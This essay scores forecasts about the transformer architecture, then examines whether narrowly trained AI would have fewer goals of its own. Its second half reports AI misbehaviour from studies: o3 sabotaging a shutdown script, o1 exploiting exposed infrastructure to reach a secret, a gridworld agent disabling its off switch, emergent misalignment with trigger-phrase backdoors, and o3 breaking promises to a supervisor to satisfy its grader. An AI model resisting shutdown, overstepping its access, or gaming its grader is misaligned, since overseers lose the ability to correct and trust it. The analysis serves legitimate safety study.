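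Forecasters' credentials are not a reliable guide to the accuracy of their predictions. In 1955 some leading computer scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, expecting significant progress on making machines use language and solve problems reserved for humans. A decade later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field, argued that its methods would soon run into trouble. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard of the time, but Dreyfus turned out to be right.

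## How accurate have predictions about AI architecture been?

Dreyfus never put a number on his prediction. Some people who have forecast the future of the transformer, the architecture behind most leading language models, gave odds and dates, so we can check how accurate they have been. Researchers have been proposing replacements for the transformer for most of the time it has existed, usually because attention takes so much computation.

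### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and attention lets information pass between tokens. An attention layer computes three new lists from each token's numbers. The query encodes what kind of information would help interpret the token, the key encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the value is the information itself. The layer scores each pair of tokens by comparing one token's query with the other's key. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of the values.

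Take the sentence "Maria took the cake from the oven and dropped it." Ignoring the other words, suppose the query for "it" scores 2 with "cake", 1 with "oven" and 0 with "Maria". The weights come out at 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new numbers for "it" come mostly from "cake". Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Transformers?*, give the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

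Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of d_k stops the scores from growing with key length, and softmax turns the scores into weights.

The model scores each token against every other, so an input of n tokens needs about n² scores. A thousand tokens need a million scores, and a million tokens need a trillion. Language models score each token only against earlier ones, which halves the number but doesn't change how fast it grows. The model also has to store the keys and values of every token it has processed. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that this takes about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights and a million tokens of text. The writer Gwern keeps a bibliography of attempts to get around the problem.

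The compute needed for the rest of a transformer layer grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Fichtl and colleagues give the layer's total as roughly n²d + nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is how many numbers represent each token. The first term is n/d times the second. If d is 8,000, then ignoring constant factors, the first term is an eighth of the second at 1,000 tokens and 125 times the second at a million. The first term hardly mattered when people gave models a page of text, but it matters a lot for an agent that has to read a company's entire codebase.

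Engineers also made attention more efficient without replacing it. FlashAttention, from 2022, does the same calculation two to four times as fast by moving less data inside the chip.

### The wager

In 2022 the researcher Jonathan Frankle bet another researcher, Sasha Rush, that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most language benchmark tasks on 1 January 2027.

Rush explained his side that October on the CS224U podcast, from a Stanford course on language understanding. He was interested in S4, a state space model, which is a very different kind of network from a transformer and was doing well on some tasks. He had also been writing a talk about how transformers had changed over five years, and had concluded that nothing important was different. The innovations were in data and training, and code from 2017 would still more or less work. He hoped that somebody in a small lab could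 still invent something radically new.

He also thought he would lose. Companies have to plan very large models years ahead, so he expected them to avoid big changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chip makers to design hardware for transformers, which would make alternatives even harder to try. He thought the transformer had won because it ran fastest on the available chips, and that it would be quite a coincidence if it were also the cleverest design.

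Frankle's reasons come from TubeGraph's summary of a later interview. He points out that researchers published many small changes to the transformer in its early days, but today's models are still close to the original design. He thinks the 2017 paper's design hit a "sweet spot" that makes big changes unattractive.

Rush and Frankle were mostly predicting whether people would switch architectures, rather than whether a better one existed. Rush called the bet one on the sociology of science as much as on language processing. If someone had published a better architecture in 2023 but nobody had paid to train a large version, Frankle could still win.

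### The odds

Two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland, turned the wager into a public question about whether "transformer models" would still lead on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. In October 2024, 13 forecasters gave transformers a 72% chance. The Metaculus forecast reached 90% during 2025, with 16 forecasters, and 98% that autumn, with 19. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price in *Is attention all you need?* was only 56% in August 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

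The gap between 98% and 64% is big for one question. Anyone who believed the probability was 98% could have bought on Manifold at 64% and expected a profit of about 53% within nine months.

Part of the explanation is probably that hardly anyone was trading. Manifold's market had 126 traders in August 2025 and only 129 the following April, and all they could win was play money. Metaculus had even fewer forecasters, but its headline figure is roughly the median, the forecast in the middle. If 12 forecasters say 98% and 7 say 40%, the median is 98% although the average is 77%. The median therefore limits the influence of a stubborn minority, which a market price does not.

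The wording probably mattered too. "Transformer-like" covers more than "transformer", so Manifold's price should have been higher, but traders also had to guess how someone would rule on borderline cases. One trader asked about hybrids, which combine attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, and got only another trader's opinion. Another asked about mixtures of experts. A third had asked Rush the same question, and Rush said they count as transformers as long as the experts do.

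Doubt about whether hybrids count as transformer-like could alone produce the whole gap. As an invented example, suppose everyone agrees that an ordinary transformer has a 60% chance of leading and a hybrid has a 40% chance. If traders think there is a 10% chance that a hybrid would count as transformer-like, the price should be 60% + 0.10 × 40%, or 64%. If they put that chance at 95%, the price should be 98%. Two groups with identical expectations about AI could therefore differ by 34 points.

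### What a hybrid does

In the hybrids that come closest to replacing attention, most layers are recurrent. A recurrent layer processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, each recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has two learned gates, one that controls how quickly old information fades from the summary and one that controls how strongly new information changes it. Because the summary never grows, the layer needs the same amount of computation for each new token, however much text came before it.

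However, a fixed-size summary can't hold everything. Fichtl and colleagues cite proofs that networks with constant memory can't copy or look up arbitrary amounts of earlier text, which even a shallow transformer can do. If a user asks for the serial number on page 3 of a 500-page manual, the summary may well not contain it. Qwen3-Next therefore has one attention layer after every three recurrent layers, which can retrieve information from any earlier token. Other developers have chosen similar proportions.

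| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 |

(The figures for Kimi K3 come from SemiAnalysis, the rest from Raschka. The Nemotron models also have layers that do other work.)

A hybrid model makes fewer attention comparisons, but doubling the length of the text still quadruples their number. Qwen3-Next, for example, uses attention in only 12 of its 48 layers, so it makes a quarter of the comparisons it would make if every layer used attention.

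### A forecast that lasted a year

On 25 July 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked the Arena rankings, in which people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. No model in the top ten was known to use an alternative to full attention, and only one such model, the hybrid MiniMax-Text-01, appeared in a top twenty. Alternatives did better among small models, where memory is limited. The researchers concluded that these alternatives "will not compete in the frontier for the foreseeable future".

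That October, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported the first hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons, on short and long texts and under reinforcement learning. Their company, Moonshot AI, used the same recurrent layers in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model it launched in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in Arena's blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, and that Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives the coding scores as 1,679 for Kimi K3, 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

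A hybrid was competing at the frontier less than a year after Fichtl and colleagues looked at the rankings. Their paper's more cautious forecast, that frontier models might begin to include hybrid elements, was right. They have also been right about pure alternatives so far.

The best evidence on both points is *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published designs. It lists no hybrids among 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from 2026, up to late September. These figures overstate the move away from attention, because its hybrids include models that only mix different kinds of attention, such as layers that cover all the text and layers that cover nearby words. Tan and colleagues also chose the releases by hand. In a separate comparison of 11 of the strongest models with downloadable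 weights, 9 were hybrids in this broad sense and 5 had recurrent layers. All 11 could still look up individual earlier tokens.

Developers haven't all moved in one direction either. MiniMax made the only alternative that Fichtl and colleagues found in a top twenty, but went back to full attention in a later model. It then switched to using sparse attention in most layers, where each token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones. Extrapolating from MiniMax's early hybrids would not have predicted its return to full attention.

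### A replacement or a variant?

Whether the hybrids count against Frankle depends on what "Transformer-like" means, which he and Rush hadn't fully worked out. When the podcast's host asked whether any model with the transformer's kind of attention would make Rush lose the bet, Rush said they would have to figure it out.

Hybrids could reasonably be called replacements. In Kimi K3, about three-quarters of the layers that pass information between tokens no longer use the method from the 2017 paper. They instead keep a running summary, as did the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. But developers still use some attention, and they kept the rest of the design, including its alternating layers and its training on predicting the next token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the model a transformer.

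Precise definitions can put very similar models in different categories. Another Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, requires attention layers to do most of the mixing of information between tokens. It counts "linear attention", which includes Kimi K3's recurrent layers, but not state space models. Kimi K3 would therefore qualify as a transformer, while Nemotron 3 Nano, whose recurrent layers are state space models, would seem not to. Yet Tan and colleagues explain that these state space layers, called Mamba-2, do a calculation that can be rewritten in a form close to linear attention.

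Market rules can also favour the existing design. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* would resolve as yes if the result was too close to call, because nothing would have clearly surpassed transformers.

"Transformer-like" is loose enough to include a model in which every fourth layer is a transformer's attention layer, so Frankle should win even if a hybrid leads. Another problem for Rush is that Kimi K3 doesn't lead on most tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Neither company publishes much about the architecture of its best models, so a leading model could already be a hybrid, or have a more unusual design, and the people judging the bet might not know.

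The classification matters much less for predicting whether AI will be specialised or general. Kimi K3 writes code, edits video and does research in astrophysics, much as a model with full attention might. More efficient attention does make it more practical to give a model very long jobs, which affects how independently it can work.

### A naive base rate

Someone who knew nothing about attention could still have made a forecast by counting. The usual method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen next time as

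(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep the rule from treating anything as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose we say that transformers have led language tasks since 2019. That makes eight years without a displacement, so the chance of one in the next year is 1/10, or 10%. For a longer period, we multiply the chances of surviving each year, which improve as the record gets longer:

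9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 = 9/14

The transformer therefore has a 36% chance of losing its place within the next five years. Counting in months instead of years gives similar results, 11% and 38%.

At the end of 2022, soon after Rush's interview, transformers had led for four years and had to last four more for Frankle to win. The rule would have given that a 56% chance, making the bet nearly even. Frankle and Rush both expected the transformer to last because they had thought about why companies wouldn't switch, and that reasoning seems to have been a better guide than the rule. By the start of 2026, the rule gave the transformer an 89% chance of lasting through the bet's final year. Manifold's 64% that April was well below this, even though the year was already partly over. This also suggests that the price reflected doubt about the definition, or neglect of the market, more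 than doubt about the technology.

As with Lindy's law, the answer depends on what one counts. Counting only the transformer's years leaves out earlier architectures. Machine translation researchers, for example, moved from statistical methods to recurrent networks in about 2014 and to transformers a few years later. That makes two replacements in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026, or three for someone who thinks hybrids have already replaced the transformer.

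| What to count | Record | Chance of a displacement next year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer's years in the lead | 0 in 8 years | 10% | 36% |
| All changes of leading architecture since 2012 | 2 in 15 years | 18% | 58% |
| The same, with hybrids as a change | 3 in 15 years | 24% | 70% |

The range from 36% to 70% comes entirely from decisions about what to include, and there are arguments for each choice. One reason to give the transformer's own record more weight is that the older changes happened when switching was easy. Rush recalls that from 2014 to 2018 one person could write a leading system in a few hundred lines of code. But Kimi K3's developers have now risked a substantial change in a very large model, which Rush had doubted developers would do, and attention that needs less computation becomes more valuable as people give models longer texts.

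### What changed instead

Forecasters focused on architecture while developers were changing how models were trained. Reinforcement learning turned models that predicted text into models that work through long problems, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that this didn't require a new network design. Someone who predicted in 2022 that transformers would still lead in 2026 could have been right without foreseeing that these models would run software projects for hours at a time. One trader in Manifold's version of the wager noticed the change and stopped betting against the transformer, expecting researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures in favour of better reinforcement learning.

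That prediction hasn't held up very well, since the hybrids spread during the same period. The two kinds of progress also help each other. A model that reasons at length produces a lot of text, which makes attention use more computing power, so reinforcement learning is a reason to want a more efficient architecture. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer writes that Moonshot used the computing power it had saved through more efficient attention and software to run Kimi K3's reinforcement learning, which used 51 million small virtual computers.

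AI companies are still looking for something better than the transformer. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of its inventors, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting a successor that will be as big an improvement as the transformer was.

### Scoring other forecasts

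In July 2020, Metaculus asked whether architectures derived from the transformer would still lead in language modelling in December 2025, and 65 forecasters eventually put the chance at 90%. The answer was almost certainly yes. Fichtl and colleagues had found no known alternative in Arena's top ten a few months before that date, and "derived" is broad enough to cover most hybrids.

The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 90% forecast scores 0.01. If Frankle wins, Metaculus' 72% from 2024 will score about 0.08, its 98% 0.0004, and Manifold's 64% about 0.13.

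All of these scores beat a coin toss, but they are weak evidence that anyone can predict the design of AI. The questions are all about whether the leading architecture will keep its lead, so a forecaster who always expects things to stay the same would get them all right. They also overlap so much that they are closer to one test than to several. The best scores came from late forecasts, and predicting what will lead in January 2027 is much easier in autumn 2025 than it was in 2022.

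Forecasts of a particular new design are harder to get right, and few have dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, contains one that does. In it, the leading company's models stop relying on written-out reasoning in about March 2027 and begin to pass much richer signals, which people can't read, from one step of their reasoning to the next. Forecasters who expect no change would say this won't happen on time.

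## Would specialised systems have fewer goals of their own?

If we know what job developers trained a future model for, we might be able to predict whether it will have goals of its own, meaning aims that neither its developers nor its users gave it. We couldn't predict this from whether the model is a transformer or a hybrid. Drexler has argued since 2019 that a system trained for a bounded task has little use for power or survival. If he is right, a collection of specialised services could be as capable as a general agent and much less dangerous.

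### The argument from bounded tasks

A bounded goal is limited in time, scope and resources, and it is finished when the task is done. Translating a contract by Friday on one rented chip is a bounded goal. Making a company as profitable as possible is not. The argument goes like this:

1. A system will seek power, or try to stop people from switching it off, only if it values these things in themselves or they help it to get something else.
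2. Training for a bounded task doesn't make a system value them in themselves, because the score depends only on the task.
3. They don't help with the task either, because it ends soon and needs few resources.
4. So a system trained for a bounded task has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off.

The argument also assumes that a system ends up pursuing only the task it was trained on. Most of the recent experiments are relevant to this assumption.

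Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (also published as *The Resource Frame*), supports step 2 by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selects whole animals. An animal that can't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so all animals' mental abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. In training, a network's weights change in the same way whether or not it will still be running next week. Drexler expects this to produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task or role. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" misleads people here because it covers both an animal's drives, which are present in every situation, and a program's targets, which are narrow and depend on context.

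In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which will give them instincts for self-preservation and dominance. I think this depends on who decides which systems survive. Drexler compares AI to domestic animals. Farmers bred cattle to be docile and productive, and companies keep the models that customers like. But wild animals would be the better comparison if AI systems ever spread by copying themselves without permission, because the best copiers would become the most common.

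Drexler accepts that AI can acquire goals in other ways, including reinforcement learning and commercial pressure. Language models also learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and get rich, and they can reproduce those people's behaviour when the context prompts it. He expects these patterns to be easier to change than an animal's drives, because they depend on context and the rest of the system isn't organised around them.

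### Instrumental convergence

Step 3 is a reply to instrumental convergence, the best-known argument for expecting AI to seek power. The argument is that many different goals give a system reasons to pursue the same means. Omohundro made an early version in 2008. Bostrom's list in *Superintelligence* includes self-preservation, resources, better technology and keeping one's present goals. More money would help a system whether its goal was to cure malaria or to make paperclips, and being switched off would stop it in either case.

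Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign the four outcomes random values, the best one requires staying on 75% of the time. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure is 99%. So staying on is better for most goals, because it keeps more options open.

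But this is a count of possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random, any more than they choose designs at random. The theorem is also about agents that pursue their goals perfectly. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the claim that power would be useful for many goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. Drexler adds that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system can reason about a goal without acting on it, as a novelist does when writing about a murderer.

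Drexler also used another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, against the broad version of instrumental convergence. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People usually cite it to show that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but it also implies that such a machine could have modest, bounded goals, which give it much less reason to gather resources.

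The size of the reduction depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose two agents, one with a day's work to do and the other with ten years' work, each face a 2% chance of being switched off this morning. The expected loss is 0.02 days of work for the first and 73 days (0.02 × 3,650) for the second. If preventing the switch-off takes half a day's work, only the ten-year agent gains by doing it.

Even so, "no reason" in step 4 is too strong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so even a short errand gives it some reason to stay on until it has finished. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of easy maths problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it could finish. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in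 7 of 100 runs, and it did this much more often without that instruction. A goal of finishing the problems is enough to explain this behaviour, even if o3 placed no value on its own existence.

Bostrom described a different difficulty with bounded goals. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted them correctly. If its only goal is to maximise the probability of success, it has a reason to build ever better counting equipment. The definition of a bounded goal avoids this by limiting resources as well as results, but only if the system treats the resource limit as part of its goal rather than as an obstacle to it.

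### Do tools turn into agents?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building tools. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. The app doesn't act on a goal, so instrumental convergence wouldn't apply to it.

Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools. Part of his reason was commercial, since a trading program that waits for somebody to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. He also thought agents would be more intelligent, because much of thinking is choosing what to do next. A system has to decide which moves to examine in a game, which data to learn from, whether to look something up and when to stop. Reinforcement learning can improve all these choices, so a system that makes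 them itself should outperform one that passively computes an answer.

A common reply is that a predictor that isn't an agent can still provide most of the ability. In 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. When each had hundreds of attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems and often more. Apparently the base models already had most of the ability, and reinforcement learning made them use it more reliably.

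But an agent's usefulness depends largely on its reliability. If a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each of them right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job about 37% of the time. At 90% per step, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts. Companies therefore have good reasons to add even a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning, since it could turn a predictor that nobody would trust with a long job into a product people pay for.

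Gwern's two reasons also have different consequences for safety. A system can choose what to think about next without acting on the world. AlphaZero, for example, decides which moves to examine, but it could print its recommended move and let a person play it. Similarly, a reasoning model can work for an hour and then simply answer a question. Such systems think like agents, but people can still use them as tools. This would be reassuring if training them to think well never gave them goals beyond answering the question.

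Stuart Armstrong made a different argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Their most powerful resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan, for almost any goal, may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could get people to consult the tool so often that the tool is in charge in practice.

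This works only if the tool ranks plans purely by their results. A developer could instead train it to rank plans by both results and human approval, or to consider only certain kinds of plan. Drexler similarly suggests rewarding AI advisers for correctly predicting what would happen after each choice. Manipulating clients' decisions wouldn't raise an adviser's score under this scheme, as it could if training rewarded good outcomes for clients. He adds that competition could still favour advisers whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. People also turn tools into agents without being manipulated, connecting language models to browsers and payment systems because the result is convenient.

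In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise an objection to the bounded-task argument that is harder to answer. They think that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants things. Difficult tasks are full of obstacles, and systems that give up score badly, so training strengthens whatever makes a system keep looking for another way round. The same tendency works on obstacles of every kind.

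One example comes from OpenAI's 2024 safety tests of o1. The model had to break into a practice server and read a secret text, but the server had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found that somebody had left open the software that managed the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command to print the secret. Nobody had trained o1 to do this specifically.

This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, and it counts against step 3, since the task was bounded and o1 still reached outside the part of the system it was supposed to attack. It is weaker evidence for a lasting goal because, as far as anyone reported, o1 stopped once it had the text. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the persistence to grow into long-term preferences as tasks become longer and AI becomes more capable. An agent that runs a company for a year has to protect its resources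 and plans. But a long job isn't the same as an endless goal, and a person can work hard on a project and still stop when it is finished.

### Narrow agents and broad predictors

A specialised system can still be an agent, as Waymo's self-driving cars are. Google has used an AI system to control the cooling in some of its data centres. The system handles only cooling, but it is an agent because it reads the sensors every few minutes and adjusts the equipment on its own. A base model covers almost every subject, but it isn't an agent because it only predicts text.

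A narrow agent can resist being switched off. In one of the tiny test worlds that Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal square. An off switch sometimes stopped it on the way, and a button elsewhere in the grid disabled the switch. One of the learning methods they tried produced an agent that made a detour to press the button. It learned to do this because it scored higher on the attempts in which it pressed the button first, even though it had no concept of being switched off.

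The grid agent couldn't apply this lesson anywhere else. If its makers had decided to delete it, it couldn't have detected or prevented this. Breadth matters because a system with a general understanding of the world can recognise a threat to its goal that it never encountered in training.

Broad predictors have the opposite limitation. A base model has learned a great deal about power and how people get it, but it doesn't have the goal of gaining it. It can still predict what a power-hungry character would do next, and if somebody connected those predictions to tools, the system would behave like an agent with the character's goals for as long as it kept imitating the character. Drexler describes this risk of imitation, which comes from broad training even without reinforcement learning.

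Systems can also gain resources without having that as a goal. Drexler compares this to a tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light. A popular service gets more computing power and its owners keep it running, though nothing in the service aims at either result. In other cases, gaining resources is the system's assigned task, as it is for an AI system that manages investments. An observer who saw only that a system's resources were growing couldn't tell these cases from power-seeking.

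### Narrow training with broad effects

The bounded-task argument depends on narrow training having narrow effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an exception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

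Two control experiments help to explain it. Models fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on the same flawed programs when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same with or without that request, so the difference must have come from what the answers implied about whoever was giving them. A model that secretly puts flaws into other people's programs is behaving like a malicious character, and training seems to have strengthened that character in general.

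The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It also gave hostile answers in other conversations, but almost only when the phrase appeared. A company that tested it without knowing the phrase would have found very little wrong.

These results count against the idea that a developer can train a general model for one job and expect the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. But they fit Drexler's account of imitation quite well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to patterns inside the model that are also active when it reads the words of morally dubious characters. They could restore normal behaviour by training it on a few hundred good examples, as one would expect if the cause were a learned pattern rather than a deep drive.

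Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training. In 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations from health, science and education to train models in traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The models did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks.

Neither experiment shows that a model has a goal, at least in the sense that matters for power-seeking. Saying that AI should rule the world is very different from taking steps to bring it about, and most of Betley and colleagues' questions needed only one short answer. Their result also depends on what the model had learned beforehand. Leitão Filho and colleagues' small network couldn't have turned hostile in this way because it was trained only on beam calculations, whereas a specialised system made from a general model has already learned about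 thousands of villains from its training text.

### Models that side with their grader

A chapter of Drexler's 2019 report argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are not equivalent to agents that seek reward. In training, reward is a signal that changes the weights, and the resulting system need not have reward as a goal. Drexler later wrote that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

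He was right that such systems need not seek reward, but some do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. It examines whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it thought its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, would reward. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so both motives lead to the same behaviour and nobody can tell which one the model is acting on.

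To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and gave them opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that they couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

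| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and minus 100 points for one that always followed the leadership. The late version mostly followed the grader and often stated this choice in its written reasoning. It was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents.

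An advantage of this method is that the test itself doesn't tell the model what the grader prefers. In earlier attempts, models sometimes recognised a stated preference as a trap and behaved well for that reason. Requiring the model to choose between two authorities also rules out a simpler explanation, that reading a lot about honesty makes a model more honest regardless of who is said to want it. Reading about honesty did have some effect, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before.

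*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* also describes tests on coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, where nothing moral is at stake. Averaged over 14 programming tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers then looked at a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat, for example by getting round the tests that check its programs. The average effect of the grader's supposed preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which fits the other group's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

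I think this is the strongest evidence against the bounded-task argument. The training presumably consisted of separate tasks, each with its own score, yet it produced an aim that wasn't part of any of them. Ordinary testing may not catch that aim, because a model that aims to please its grader will also try to do well on the test.

This goal is strange, though, and may be limited. If a model's only goal is a high score on its current task, gathering resources for next year would do little to serve it. A model that sought a high score to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, would be more worrying. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish between the two. Both kinds of model would behave the same way while being graded, but they might behave very differently when they weren't.

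The versions in this experiment also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3. But if a model already does whatever it predicts the grader will reward, safety training may only teach it that the grader now rewards good behaviour.

### Why varied training may matter

If reward-seeking comes from reinforcement learning in general, specialised systems trained that way would seek reward too. But a second study suggests that the variety of training matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

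An earlier and simpler model, in the blog post *Physics of RL*, helps to show why. It divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to please the grader and those in which it relies on a skill specific to the task. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever succeeds more often. In a stripped-down version, each round of training changes the odds of grader-reasoning like this:

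new odds = old odds × (success rate with grader-reasoning ÷ success rate without it)

Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and that this raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. The odds that it reasons about the grader then grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. Suppose also that after 10 rounds on any one task, its task-specific skill has caught up and reasoning about the grader no longer helps. (In practice the skill would catch up gradually, and all the numbers are invented.) Here is what happens in 40 rounds of training.

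| Training | Attempts that involve grader-reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|
| One task, 40 rounds | 5.9% |
| Four tasks, 10 rounds each, habit doesn't transfer | 5.9% |
| Four tasks, 10 rounds each, habit transfers fully | 94% |

With one task, reasoning about the grader has an advantage for only the first 10 rounds. With four tasks, the advantage lasts for all 40 rounds, because the model has to learn a new skill for each task but can reason about the grader in the same way on all of them. The computing power is the same in both cases.

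The middle row shows how much depends on transfer. The simulations in *Physics of RL* likewise assume that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than ordinary skills. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the grader. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and isn't considered a worry. Varied training should favour every widely useful habit, including careful checking and ordinary good reasoning.

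Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour because they lead to high scores, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise. It mentions that inoculation prompting can help. In this technique, developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to behave in the ways they expect the scores to encourage, so that it can score well without learning to go against their wishes.

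If the framework's prediction holds up, specialised systems have an advantage that doesn't depend on what they know. A system trained on one kind of task benefits less from learning a strategy that works on all of them. But in the simple model, grader-reasoning can still take over even on a single task if it starts with a big advantage and the task-specific skill is slow to learn. A programming task with tests that are easy to cheat on could meet these conditions.

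The advantage is also smaller when developers make specialised systems the way most now do, by starting from a general model. If that model has already been through varied reinforcement learning, it may have learned to please graders. Training it further on one narrow task wouldn't necessarily remove the habit, because pleasing graders helps on that task too.

### Which claims need a general agent?

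People who say that specialised AI would have fewer goals of its own may be thinking of different dangers. The table sorts the main claims by what a system needs for each claim to apply.

| Claim about the system | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It gathers money or influence far beyond its job | A general agent with a long-term goal |
| It behaves well in tests so that it can pursue another aim later | A general agent with a long-term goal |
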